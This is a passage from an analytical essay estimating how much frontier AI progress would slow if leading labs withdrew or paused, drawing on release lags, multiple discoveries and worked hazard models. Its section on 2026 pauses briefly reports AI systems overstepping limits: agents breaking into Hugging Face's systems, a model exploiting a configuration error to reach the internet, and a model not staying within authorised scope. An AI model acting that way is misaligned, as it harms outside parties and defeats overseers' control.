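Removing OpenAI matters much more than removing Anthropic or Google because OpenAI set 13 of the 18 records. Anthropic and Google were usually close behind, so removing either one alone changes almost nothing. But as with the vaccines, removing all three causes a delay about twice the sum of the separate delays, because when only one company is removed, the other two can still take its place.

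Several developers outside the three release their models' weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. R1, one such model, trailed the first model at its level by 34 days. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from April 2026, trailed by 260 days, and Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, trailed by 133. Epoch warns that developers of such models may tune them more aggressively to do well on tests, in which case the real gaps are longer.

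A single score can also hide differences between capabilities. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, an overall score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. Removing OpenAI that month would have lowered the best overall score but not the best software engineering score, which may be the one that matters to someone worried about AI speeding up AI research.

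### What followers learn from the leader

Both tables assume that every other company would have released the same models on the same dates, even if it had never seen the missing company's work. This is the main flaw in using follower lags to measure replaceability.

The lag between a leading lab's release and a rival's can understate how much sooner a capability arrived because of the leader. Suppose a rival would need 14 months to reach the capability alone, but only four once it has seen the leader's model. We observe a lag of four months, but without the leader the capability would have come 14 months later. An observed lag is the shorter of the time needed to copy and the time needed to finish independently, and we can't tell which from the dates alone. The lag can also overstate the leader's effect, because a rival may hold back a finished model for safety tests or a planned launch,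 and might have released it sooner with nobody ahead.

A lab can copy the leader in several ways. It may learn only that an approach works, which is enough to justify spending on it. It may read the leader's papers, or train its own model on the leader's outputs, a technique called distillation. *America First*, an essay on whether the United States could slow AI progress by itself, considers the possibility that Chinese labs depend on distillation. If they did, they would slow down whenever American labs did, and no treaty with China would be necessary.

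The essay says that Kimi K3 certainly borrowed something from American models, but that Chinese labs also invented several techniques American labs now rely on. It calls its argument speculative and suggests measuring how much of each non-US release derives from what public US models could already do. Nobody seems to have a good figure for this.

That figure would matter a great deal in assessing the claim that removing OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together would cause a delay of 5 to 10 years. The index puts the delay at about four months. People who make the larger claim think most other developers are following these three, pursuing dead ends or not seriously trying. If they are right, the four months measure how fast the others copy. They offer no calculation, and their claim is hard to reconcile with the techniques Chinese labs have contributed. But four months is too short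 if much of the other developers' progress came from distillation.

Very short lags are better evidence of independence than medium ones. Training and testing a frontier model takes months, so OpenAI can't have built GPT-5.2 in the 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro appeared. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day in February 2026 as OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, and the two scored within about a point of each other. In each case, one company must have done nearly all its work without seeing the other's model. A lag of 100 days or more, like those after o1 and GPT-5, leaves enough time for a follower to change direction.

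Two labs that reach the same result at the same time may not have done so independently, since both may have built on something that one of them showed a year earlier. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic were both training reasoning models by 2026, but OpenAI had released the first one. To find out whether other teams would have had an idea without its originator, we need to look at the work they did before the originator announced anything.

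### Methods that two teams found

Machine learning has some well-dated multiple discoveries. One is the variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress examples such as images into a few numbers and to generate new examples from them. Diederik Kingma and Max Welling at the University of Amsterdam posted *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* on 20 December 2013. Danilo Rezende, Shakir Mohamed and Daan Wierstra at DeepMind posted *Stochastic Backpropagation and Approximate Inference in Deep Generative Models* on 16 January 2014. Both papers showed how to train a network that has a random step in the middle by moving the randomness outside the part being trained.

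The DeepMind team couldn't have done its experiments in 27 days, and Kingma and Welling acknowledge in a later version of their paper that the other team worked independently. With only one of the two teams, the method would have come at most a few weeks later. This multiple discovery would pass even Patinkin's test, since the shared idea is the central message of both papers.

Scaling laws are a less clear case of multiple discovery. They are formulas that predict how much a model's errors will fall as developers increase its size, training data or computing power. Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu published such formulas for several kinds of model in December 2017. Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues published another version in September 2019, and Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known one in January 2020. Kaplan's team knew about Baidu's paper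 but writes that Rosenfeld's appeared after they had finished their own work, so the Kaplan and Rosenfeld results look independent of each other.

So at least two teams could have produced scaling laws without OpenAI, one of them two years earlier. But OpenAI acted on the finding in a way that Baidu hadn't. Within months it published GPT-3, a language model more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2. Scaling laws are a multiple discovery if the formula is what counts, but there are far fewer candidates if the discovery was the decision to spend heavily because of it. Baidu's paper, like Mendel's results, was in print well before many people acted on the idea.

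### Radford and GPT

People who think labs are hard to replace often cite Alec Radford, the first author of OpenAI's 2018 paper on GPT. They argue that small teams with unpopular ideas made many of the breakthroughs at big labs, and they doubt that someone else would have produced GPT a month later if Radford had retired early.

To make GPT, OpenAI trained a transformer to predict the next word in thousands of books, then trained it a little more on each task, such as answering questions. Other teams had published much of this method before GPT came out in June 2018. In 2015, Andrew Dai and Quoc Le at Google trained networks to predict the next word before training them on specific tasks. Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder published a more effective version in January 2018. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017. So the ingredients were already public, and at least two other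 teams had combined most of them.

Google published BERT, a similar system that soon became more widely used, four months after GPT. But the BERT team had read the GPT paper and made one version of BERT the same size as GPT to compare the two, so we can't infer from BERT how long Google would have taken alone. The earlier work by Howard and Ruder is better evidence and suggests that pre-training a transformer on text would have come within a year or so without Radford.

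OpenAI then kept building larger versions of GPT, which writes text from left to right, when most researchers saw more use in models like BERT, which fill in missing words. Nobody has found a second team with the same plan in 2018. It looks like the kind of idea that Clancy considers fragile, one whose importance few people could see beforehand, and others could easily have taken several years to reach it.

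But a late start might not have delayed today's models by the same amount. Chips kept getting better and cheaper for reasons unrelated to language models, including video games. A company that discovered the value of scale in 2022 instead of 2019 could have trained a large model immediately and skipped several smaller ones. However, investors paid for so many data centres in large part because GPT-3 and ChatGPT succeeded, so a company that made the discovery later would have had fewer data centres to use.

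### The dispute over o1

In September 2024, OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, which write out a long series of steps before they answer. OpenAI trained them with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Those who think OpenAI was irreplaceable here accept that many researchers were already trying similar things on a small scale, but argue that other companies needed a striking demonstration before they would put serious money into the approach.

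Research published before OpenAI released o1 is good evidence that others were already working on similar methods. In 2022, Eric Zelikman and colleagues at Stanford and Google published a method for training a model on its own reasoning steps that led to correct answers. *DeepSeekMath* is stronger evidence, because DeepSeek published it in February 2024, seven months before o1, and it introduced the reinforcement learning algorithm that DeepSeek later used for R1.

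DeepSeek had used the algorithm behind R1 in early 2024, on a small model for mathematics. It released R1, a large general model, 130 days after o1-preview, and credited OpenAI's o1 models in its paper with being the first to get better results from longer reasoning. Moonshot announced a comparable model in the same week as R1. OpenAI had hidden o1's reasoning steps and hadn't published its training recipe, so neither company had instructions to follow. But both knew that the approach worked at scale, which may have been the most valuable information.

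In Epoch's data, the best score rose by about 6 points a year among models without reasoning, and by 14 points a year once there were reasoning models. If nobody had found reasoning and the slower trend had continued, a rough estimate is that models would have matched o1's score in about April 2026, some 16 months after its release. The index gives a gap of 104 days, assuming that rivals would have kept to their actual dates.

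| If o1 had never existed | Delay before another model reached its score |
|---|---|
| Rivals needed nothing from OpenAI | 3 to 4 months |
| Rivals still found reasoning, but later | Somewhere in between |
| Nobody found reasoning | About 16 months |

The last row seems too pessimistic, given how much DeepSeek had already done. A delay of six months to a year is a reasonable guess, but nobody outside these companies knows what they were planning to spend before September 2024. Internal budgets or records of large training runs from the summer of 2024 would settle much of the dispute. If several labs had already set aside thousands of chips for reasoning models, OpenAI's demonstration can't have mattered much.

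Neither case applies directly to a lab that leaves the field now, because its rivals would keep what they had already learned from it. The risk is losing ideas that only that lab has, and outsiders can't know how many there are.

### The pauses of 2026

Two leading labs paused some of their work in 2026. After its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. On 19 August, in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the situation to a yellow flag in motor racing, when drivers slow down and may not overtake, though the labs had no formal agreement.

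OpenAI stopped again in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. During the pause, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its systems, then fixed the weaknesses they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's statement that training and internal use of its frontier models resumed on 1 October. OpenAI didn't announce the restart until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

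OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September that in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

Rivals did move ahead that autumn. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, publishes its own index. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put Google's model first on 28 October, although only selected users could try it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November and took first place on both indexes. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give it an ECI score of 174. The previous high was 169, for GPT-6 Astra, whose score had risen since its release. OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked second on 17 November. Zvi's *AI #195* reports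 that it matched Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index, so OpenAI trailed there for only eight days.

Of these events, the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest to removing a competitor. Suppose the model would have come out in October and scored above 169. Shelving it would then have delayed the first score above 169 by 9 to 39 days, to 9 November, and made Anthropic the first to reach it instead of OpenAI. Anthropic's argument about pausing alone predicts such a small delay and change of winner. But nobody outside OpenAI knows what the model would have scored. The shelving also affected only the release, so OpenAI may have had the capability in October anyway.

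How long the previous leader stayed ahead also depends on how certain we want to be. GPT-6 Astra kept the top score for 67 days. But Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 just 19 days after Astra, and Bogaart and colleagues put the probability that Astra was the more capable of the two at only 72%. Even when two models are firmly tied on the index, it can be unclear which lab would reach a particular capability first. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's office. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

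The pauses were too short to have a visible effect. In Epoch's table, the gaps between successive records after Claude 3 Opus range from 16 to 104 days, with a standard deviation of about 25 days. If an 11-day pause delayed the next record by exactly 11 days, an analyst would need roughly 40 such pauses to have an 80% chance of detecting the delay at the usual level of statistical significance.

Rivals also had little chance to respond. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September and Claude Haiku 5.5 on 7 October, and IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* remarks that the industry's releases that week did not look like a pause. But Anthropic must have trained at least the first of these models largely before OpenAI stopped, so its release reflects decisions made months earlier and doesn't show whether Anthropic sped up or slowed down because a competitor was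 absent. A rival that expected OpenAI back within weeks also had no reason to order more chips or hire more people.

The August pauses are even harder to interpret because they overlapped. If only OpenAI had paused, we could have compared Anthropic's progress with its earlier pace. But both companies held back some of their work, so a slower month could have come from either company's pause, from each copying the other's caution, or from the security problems they shared.

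A useful test would need one lab to stop for longer than the usual follower lag, say six months, while the others continued. The lab would have to stop internal research as well as releases, and announce this early enough for rivals to change their plans. Outsiders would also need to know when each lab first had a capability internally. In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Such evaluators could record those dates without waiting for a lab to stop.

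## A worked estimate for one lab's withdrawal

Suppose a leading AI lab is thinking of stopping, and its managers want to know how much difference that would make. The lab and most of its numbers are invented, but the gaps between rivals come from Epoch AI's records. The managers need at least two estimates, because their lab works on some things that every rival is also pursuing and on others that nobody else is.

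### Case A: a capability every lab wants

Case A is an AI system that can finish a month's programming work unsupervised nine times out of ten, for less than a programmer would charge. Every frontier lab is trying to build one. With all of them working on it, the expected wait is 24 months. The lab that might leave has a hazard share of 35%, the largest of any lab.

If the labs search independently, the hazard-share formula gives an average delay of 24 × 0.35/0.65, or 12.9 months. In 65% of cases another lab would have been first anyway, so the withdrawal causes no delay. In the other 35%, the remaining labs need about another 37 months (24/0.65).

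A three-year lag doesn't fit Epoch AI's data, in which the ten recorded lags range from 23 to 352 days, with a median of about 3.4 months. If lags averaged 37 months and varied as the model predicts, the chance of all ten being under a year would be about three in a million.

That comparison is slightly unfair, because beating a record is a much smaller step than reaching a capability two years away. But such a capability is mostly a long series of small steps, and good and bad luck partly cancel out across them. Suppose three equal labs are working towards the capability, and the first reaches it after 24 months on average. If the whole capability is a single step with a constant hazard rate, the second lab finishes 36 months after the first on average. If it takes 12 steps in order, each with a constant hazard rate, the average gap is about seven months. The recorded gaps are shorter still,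 probably in part because labs copy each other.

The follower lag is therefore the better starting point for Case A. With a lead of 3.4 months, the average delay is 35% × 3.4, or 1.2 months.

Two adjustments widen the range. The recorded lag may understate the delay without the leader, because followers learn from the leader. For o1, the delay would likely have been roughly two to three times the recorded lag. But tripling the lag is probably too much for a lab that leaves now, since its rivals would keep what they have already learned.

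The rivals may also speed up or slow down. If they work at *k* times their old speed and the lost lead adds *L* months, the average delay is (24 + L)/k − 24. In the square-root examples of the patent-race models, going from three firms to two made the remaining two 6% faster in Loury's version and 17% slower in Lee and Wilde's.

| Assumption | Average delay | Delay if the lab would have been first |
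|---|---|---|
| Independent hazard rates | 12.9 months | 36.9 months |
| Recorded lag, rivals 6% faster | None | 1.8 months |
| Lag doubled, rivals keep their pace | 2.4 months | 6.8 months |
| Lag tripled, rivals 17% slower | 9 months | 17 months |

The third row is a reasonable central estimate, and the second and fourth give a range of zero to nine months. The range isn't a confidence interval, because nobody has measured how rivals respond to a frontier lab's exit. The first row matters if the capability depends on one missing idea.

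Over two years, the rivals' pace matters about as much as the lab's lead. If rivals slow by only 5%, the delay grows by 1.3 months, slightly more than the lab's recorded lead adds. An estimate for a real lab should therefore examine what rivals would do with their budgets as carefully as who is ahead today.

### Who would get there instead

Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes OpenAI and Anthropic as the two companies setting the pace, and calls their race the most pivotal in the industry. The index scores from autumn 2026 are consistent with this. If either company left, the other would be the most likely to replace it, with Google not far behind. For a programming capability like Case A, Anthropic looks especially likely to replace OpenAI, because its best model was already ahead on software engineering in September.

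A company outside the three is less likely to win in the absent lab's place. Suppose the other two leading labs have hazard shares of 25% and 20%, and everyone else shares the last 20%. By the formula, an outsider such as xAI, DeepSeek or Moonshot would win 31% of the races that the absent lab would have won. But outsiders have trailed the best of the three by about four months on average, and a lab that advances steadily from four months behind rarely wins, so the true figure is probably well below 31%.

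The successor could also depend on how the lab leaves. If it closes and most of its researchers join one rival, that rival might become the most likely successor, even if it had been third.

### Case B: a method nobody else is looking for

In Case B, the same lab is developing an unusual training method that makes a model's reasoning much easier for people to check. Three of the lab's researchers believe in the method, and nobody elsewhere is working on anything like it. The chance that somebody outside the lab finds it is 5% a year.

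If the lab drops the method just before finishing it and publishes nothing, the chance that nobody else has found it is 77% after five years (0.95^5) and 60% after ten. The median wait is about 14 years, and the average is 20 because some waits are very long.

The lab might also have failed. Suppose its own chance of success was 30% a year. The expected wait is then a little under three years with the lab (1/0.35) and 20 years without it, so its withdrawal still causes an average delay of about 17 years.

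The 5% yearly chance probably wouldn't stay constant. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, an essay on what happens when restrictions on AI training end, mentions that AI tools may substantially speed up research. If the yearly chance rose by one percentage point each year, the median wait would fall from 14 years to eight. The yearly chance could also fall to zero if the field moved on to models for which the method doesn't work.

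In Case B, the managers can shorten the delay by publishing the method before they leave. If other labs notice the method and want to use it, its loss is then no longer a reason to stay. Publishing wouldn't help in Case A if the aim of stopping is to delay the capability.

### One lab, two answers

The lab is equally talented in both cases, but more people outside it are looking in Case A. Its rivals account for 65% of a large total hazard rate there, compared with about 14% of a small one (5% out of 35%) in Case B. So how replaceable a lab is depends on what others would have to replace.

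The two delays measure different things, so taking a simple average of them would be a mistake. If the managers care about a dangerous capability, they should start from Case A and ask how likely it is that the capability depends on something like Case B. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the capability needs the lab's unusual method and that nobody finds a way around it. In those cases the delay averages 20 years, and in the other 90% the central estimate for Case A applies.

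The overall average delay is 0.9 × 2.4 + 0.1 × 240, or about 26 months, but almost none of the possible outcomes are close to that. There is no delay in nearly 60% of cases, a delay of around seven months in about 30%, and usually a delay of many years in the other 10%. Those three figures are much more useful to the managers than the average, which would nearly double if they raised the 10% to 20%, and they probably couldn't defend either percentage very well.

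If the managers care mainly about whether safer methods get developed, they should start from Case B, where the lab looks hard to replace. A lab can therefore be right both that its rivals would soon build the same dangerous system and that its safety research would be badly missed. But the second claim supports continuing the safety research, which may not require the lab to keep building frontier models.

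### Three labs leaving at once

In the independent model for Case A, the three leading labs have 80% of the total hazard rate between them.

| Labs absent | Combined hazard share | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| The leader | 35% | 12.9 months |
| The second lab | 25% | 8 months |
| The third lab | 20% | 6 months |
| The leader and the second lab | 60% | 36 months |
| All three | 80% | 96 months |

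The delays from each lab leaving alone add up to 27 months, but if all three leave, the delay is eight years. The third lab adds six months if it leaves alone and five years if it leaves last. There is no correct way to split the eight years among the labs. Each lab can truthfully say that leaving alone would achieve fairly little, even though all three leaving would achieve a lot.

This bears on a LessWrong commenter's claim that if OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind stopped, it would add a "plausible" 5 to 10 years. The comment appears on *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, where Samin argues that Anthropic's participation makes the race more dangerous. The commenter was replying to someone who doubted that Anthropic stopping alone would lead to meaningfully better outcomes.

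The eight years in the table falls within the commenter's range. With an expected wait of 24 months, a five-year delay requires the three labs to have a combined hazard share of 71%, and a ten-year delay requires 83%. Those shares could be right, but assuming independent hazard rates overstated the delay from losing one lab and probably overstates the delay from losing three. Removing all three from Epoch AI's index gave an average delay of only about four months.

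The four-month lag doesn't account for whatever the outsiders learned from the three labs, so we can ask how much slower the outsiders would have to become for the claim to be true. If the leaders are 24 months away from a capability, companies four months behind them are about 28 months away.

| Outsiders' speed without the three labs | Time they need | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 28 months | 4 months |
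| Half | 56 months | 32 months |
| One third | 84 months | 5 years |
| One fifth | 140 months | Almost 10 years |

For the commenter to be right, the rest of the industry would have to slow to between a third and a fifth of its present speed. That could happen if outsiders depend on the three labs as heavily as the commenter thinks, or if investors lost interest after the three most successful companies gave up. But Chinese labs have invented techniques of their own, and if the three labs closed, thousands of experienced researchers would be looking for work. A halving seems more plausible than a fall to one fifth, and it would make the delay closer to three years than to ten. This is a judgment, and a good measurement of how much outsiders depend on the three labs could overturn it.

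The commenter also argues that getting any one lab to stop would matter because it is a step towards all three stopping. For example, suppose the leader's exit makes it 10 percentage points more likely that the other two labs also stop, and that losing all three means a delay of 32 months. The leader's influence on the others would then add about three months of delay on average, more than the 2.4 months its exit causes directly.

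### Replies to "someone else would do it"

Another comment on Samin's page makes the argument most plainly. The commenter writes that investors would keep paying for AI research and researchers would keep doing it for money, so Anthropic is "just the middleman". This fairly describes Case A, where rivals already have plans that the money could fund, but not Case B, because investors can't move their money to a project that no one has proposed.

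The estimate also assumes that the amount of money doesn't depend on who is competing. In 2023, a critic of Anthropic guessed that the company's existence had already brought advanced AI three to five months closer, mostly because competition led OpenAI to release ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier. Those releases then attracted investment, talent and orders for chips, and the critic expected the effects to compound. If that is right, a competitor's exit would slow the rest of the industry, as in Lee and Wilde's model.

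The main objection to this guess is that releasing a product some months early doesn't necessarily bring advanced AI forward by the same number of months. OpenAI and its established rivals already had plenty of money in 2022 and would have continued their research whenever ChatGPT came out. If investors respond to how long the public has been excited, an early release speeds up everything that follows, but if they respond to what the best model can do, ChatGPT's release date mattered little so long as GPT-4 came out on schedule. Investors probably respond to both. Early excitement also brought early attention from policymakers, who could slow the industry down, so even the direction of the overall effect is uncertain.

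Other replies are about politics. *A frontier AI company should shut down*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks whether governments would ignore a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars that closed because it thought its product might cause human extinction. The essay admits that a shutdown probably wouldn't lead to coordination or good regulation by itself, but argues that it would show other companies that coordination might be possible. A commenter replies that the public would notice only if OpenAI or Anthropic did it, because most people would assume that a weaker company had run out of money and was making excuses.

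In a discussion titled *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, one participant expects politicians to dismiss a pause as arrogance or hype unless the company can point to a clear problem that outsiders could partly solve. The participant argues that outsiders took notice of Anthropic's Mythos model because it presented such a problem.

One of the people who worked on Anthropic's revised *Responsible Scaling Policy* made a fuller case against promising to pause alone when the company released it in 2026. The argument has three main parts:

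- **Rivals' response.** Some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a pause as an opportunity. It would energise them and probably help them to raise money and recruit staff.
- **Credibility.** The leader of a race is in the best position to propose a draw. A lab that has dropped out has less to offer the others.
- **Timing.** A company has to write its commitment before it knows what the evidence will look like. In May 2025, Anthropic tightened its safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that a model's risk was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A promise to pause could therefore take effect long before anyone could persuade other companies or governments to act.

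The point about timing is the strongest, and it doesn't depend on replaceability. Even if a pause would delay a capability by a year, a company might reasonably refuse to promise one at a threshold it can't measure well. Under the same defence, a pause could still be right in some future circumstances, so it is a much weaker case against ever pausing than against a binding promise.

The claim about rivals is more open to doubt. It's a prediction by someone whose employer benefits from continuing, and no frontier lab has stopped for long enough to test it. But it matters a great deal to the estimate, because if a pause made rivals just 10% faster over two years, the central delay of 2.4 months would disappear.

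The managers also have to weigh the delay from withdrawing against the effect of a different lab winning. A commenter on Samin's page imagines someone at Anthropic who puts the risk of catastrophe at 15% if Anthropic builds human-level AI and 30% if another company does. If the lab in Case A is the safer one, its 35% chance of winning brings the overall risk down to about 25%, and its exit would raise that to 30%. To offset that increase, each of the 2.4 months of delay would have to reduce the risk by about 2.2 percentage points, which is a large reduction for one month. With a nine-month delay, each month would have to reduce it by only 0.6 points.

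This calculation assumes that only the first company to succeed matters. Another commenter objects that a careful winner doesn't stop careless companies from building the same thing afterwards. If those companies would still build it, being first reduces the risk by less than the two percentages suggest, and the lab gives up less by leaving.

### Whether a paused lab catches up

A lab that pauses for six months may end up less than six months behind. AI Impacts describes two simple possibilities. In one, progress follows an underlying curve, and the lab returns to it as soon as the pause ends. In the other, the lab resumes at its old rate from where it stopped, so it loses the full six months. AI Impacts thinks the truth is somewhere between the two but doesn't claim to know where, and doubts that history offers a close enough parallel to settle it.

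Full recovery seems unlikely. Labs learn by doing, so a very large training run will probably go better if the lab did one a tenth of the size the year before. A lab with a better model also earns more money, attracts better researchers, collects more useful data and has better AI tools for its own research. A lab that paused would lose some of each advantage.

Most of the essay is about government limits on training, which would apply to many labs at once. A lab that pauses alone can study what its rivals release in the meantime, which should help it catch up. But its customers and staff can move to those rivals more easily than if every lab had stopped.

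To see the effect on the date, suppose a steady leader is 3.4 months ahead and pauses for six months.

| Lost time the lab makes up | How late the lab is | Who is first | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | The follower | 3.4 months |
| 25% | 4.5 months | The follower | 3.4 months |
| 50% | 3 months | The paused lab | 3 months |
| 75% | 1.5 months | The paused lab | 1.5 months |
| All | 0 | The paused lab | None |

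The lab keeps its lead if it makes up more than about 43% of the lost time. But the more it makes up, the less the pause delays the capability, and if it catches up completely, there is no delay. The lab can still use the pause for safety research, which may be worth doing even then.

If many labs pause and then catch up together, progress that would have taken years could happen in a few months. AI Impacts considers this bad for safety because researchers can do more useful work when the models they study are close to the dangerous ones, and catching up quickly would shorten the time they have with such models.

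The delay also depends on what the lab stops doing. If it only holds back releases, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, its researchers can keep training models and learning, and it may have almost nothing to catch up on. If it stops training, it loses more. Outsiders can therefore infer little about the delay from an announcement that a lab has "paused" until they know which kind of pause it is.

### Common errors and how to spot them

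| Error | Sign that someone has made it |
|---|---|
| Adding up or dividing replaceability | The estimator adds the delays from single exits, or divides a delay for several labs among them |
| Treating a base rate as a delay | There is a percentage of multiples, but no period in which the second team had to finish |
| Hiding a gamble in an average | There is one number of months, and no chance that the delay is zero |
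| Calling a whole lab replaceable | Nobody has named the capability or method that others would have to produce |
| Fitting the description to the answer | The definition of the capability changed after somebody found, or failed to find, a rival |
| Assuming that followers work alone | The estimate uses release dates and makes no allowance for copying |
| Keeping rivals frozen | The other labs keep the same budgets and staff for years after a competitor has gone |
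| Confusing leaving now with never having existed | The evidence is an old breakthrough that every rival has already learned from |
| Treating a pause as a closure | The estimate doesn't say where the staff and chips go, or how much lost time the lab makes up |
| Forgetting the successor | There is a delay, but no view on who would be first instead or how careful they would be |
| Making a claim that can't fail | "Someone else would do it" comes without a date by which they would have done it |
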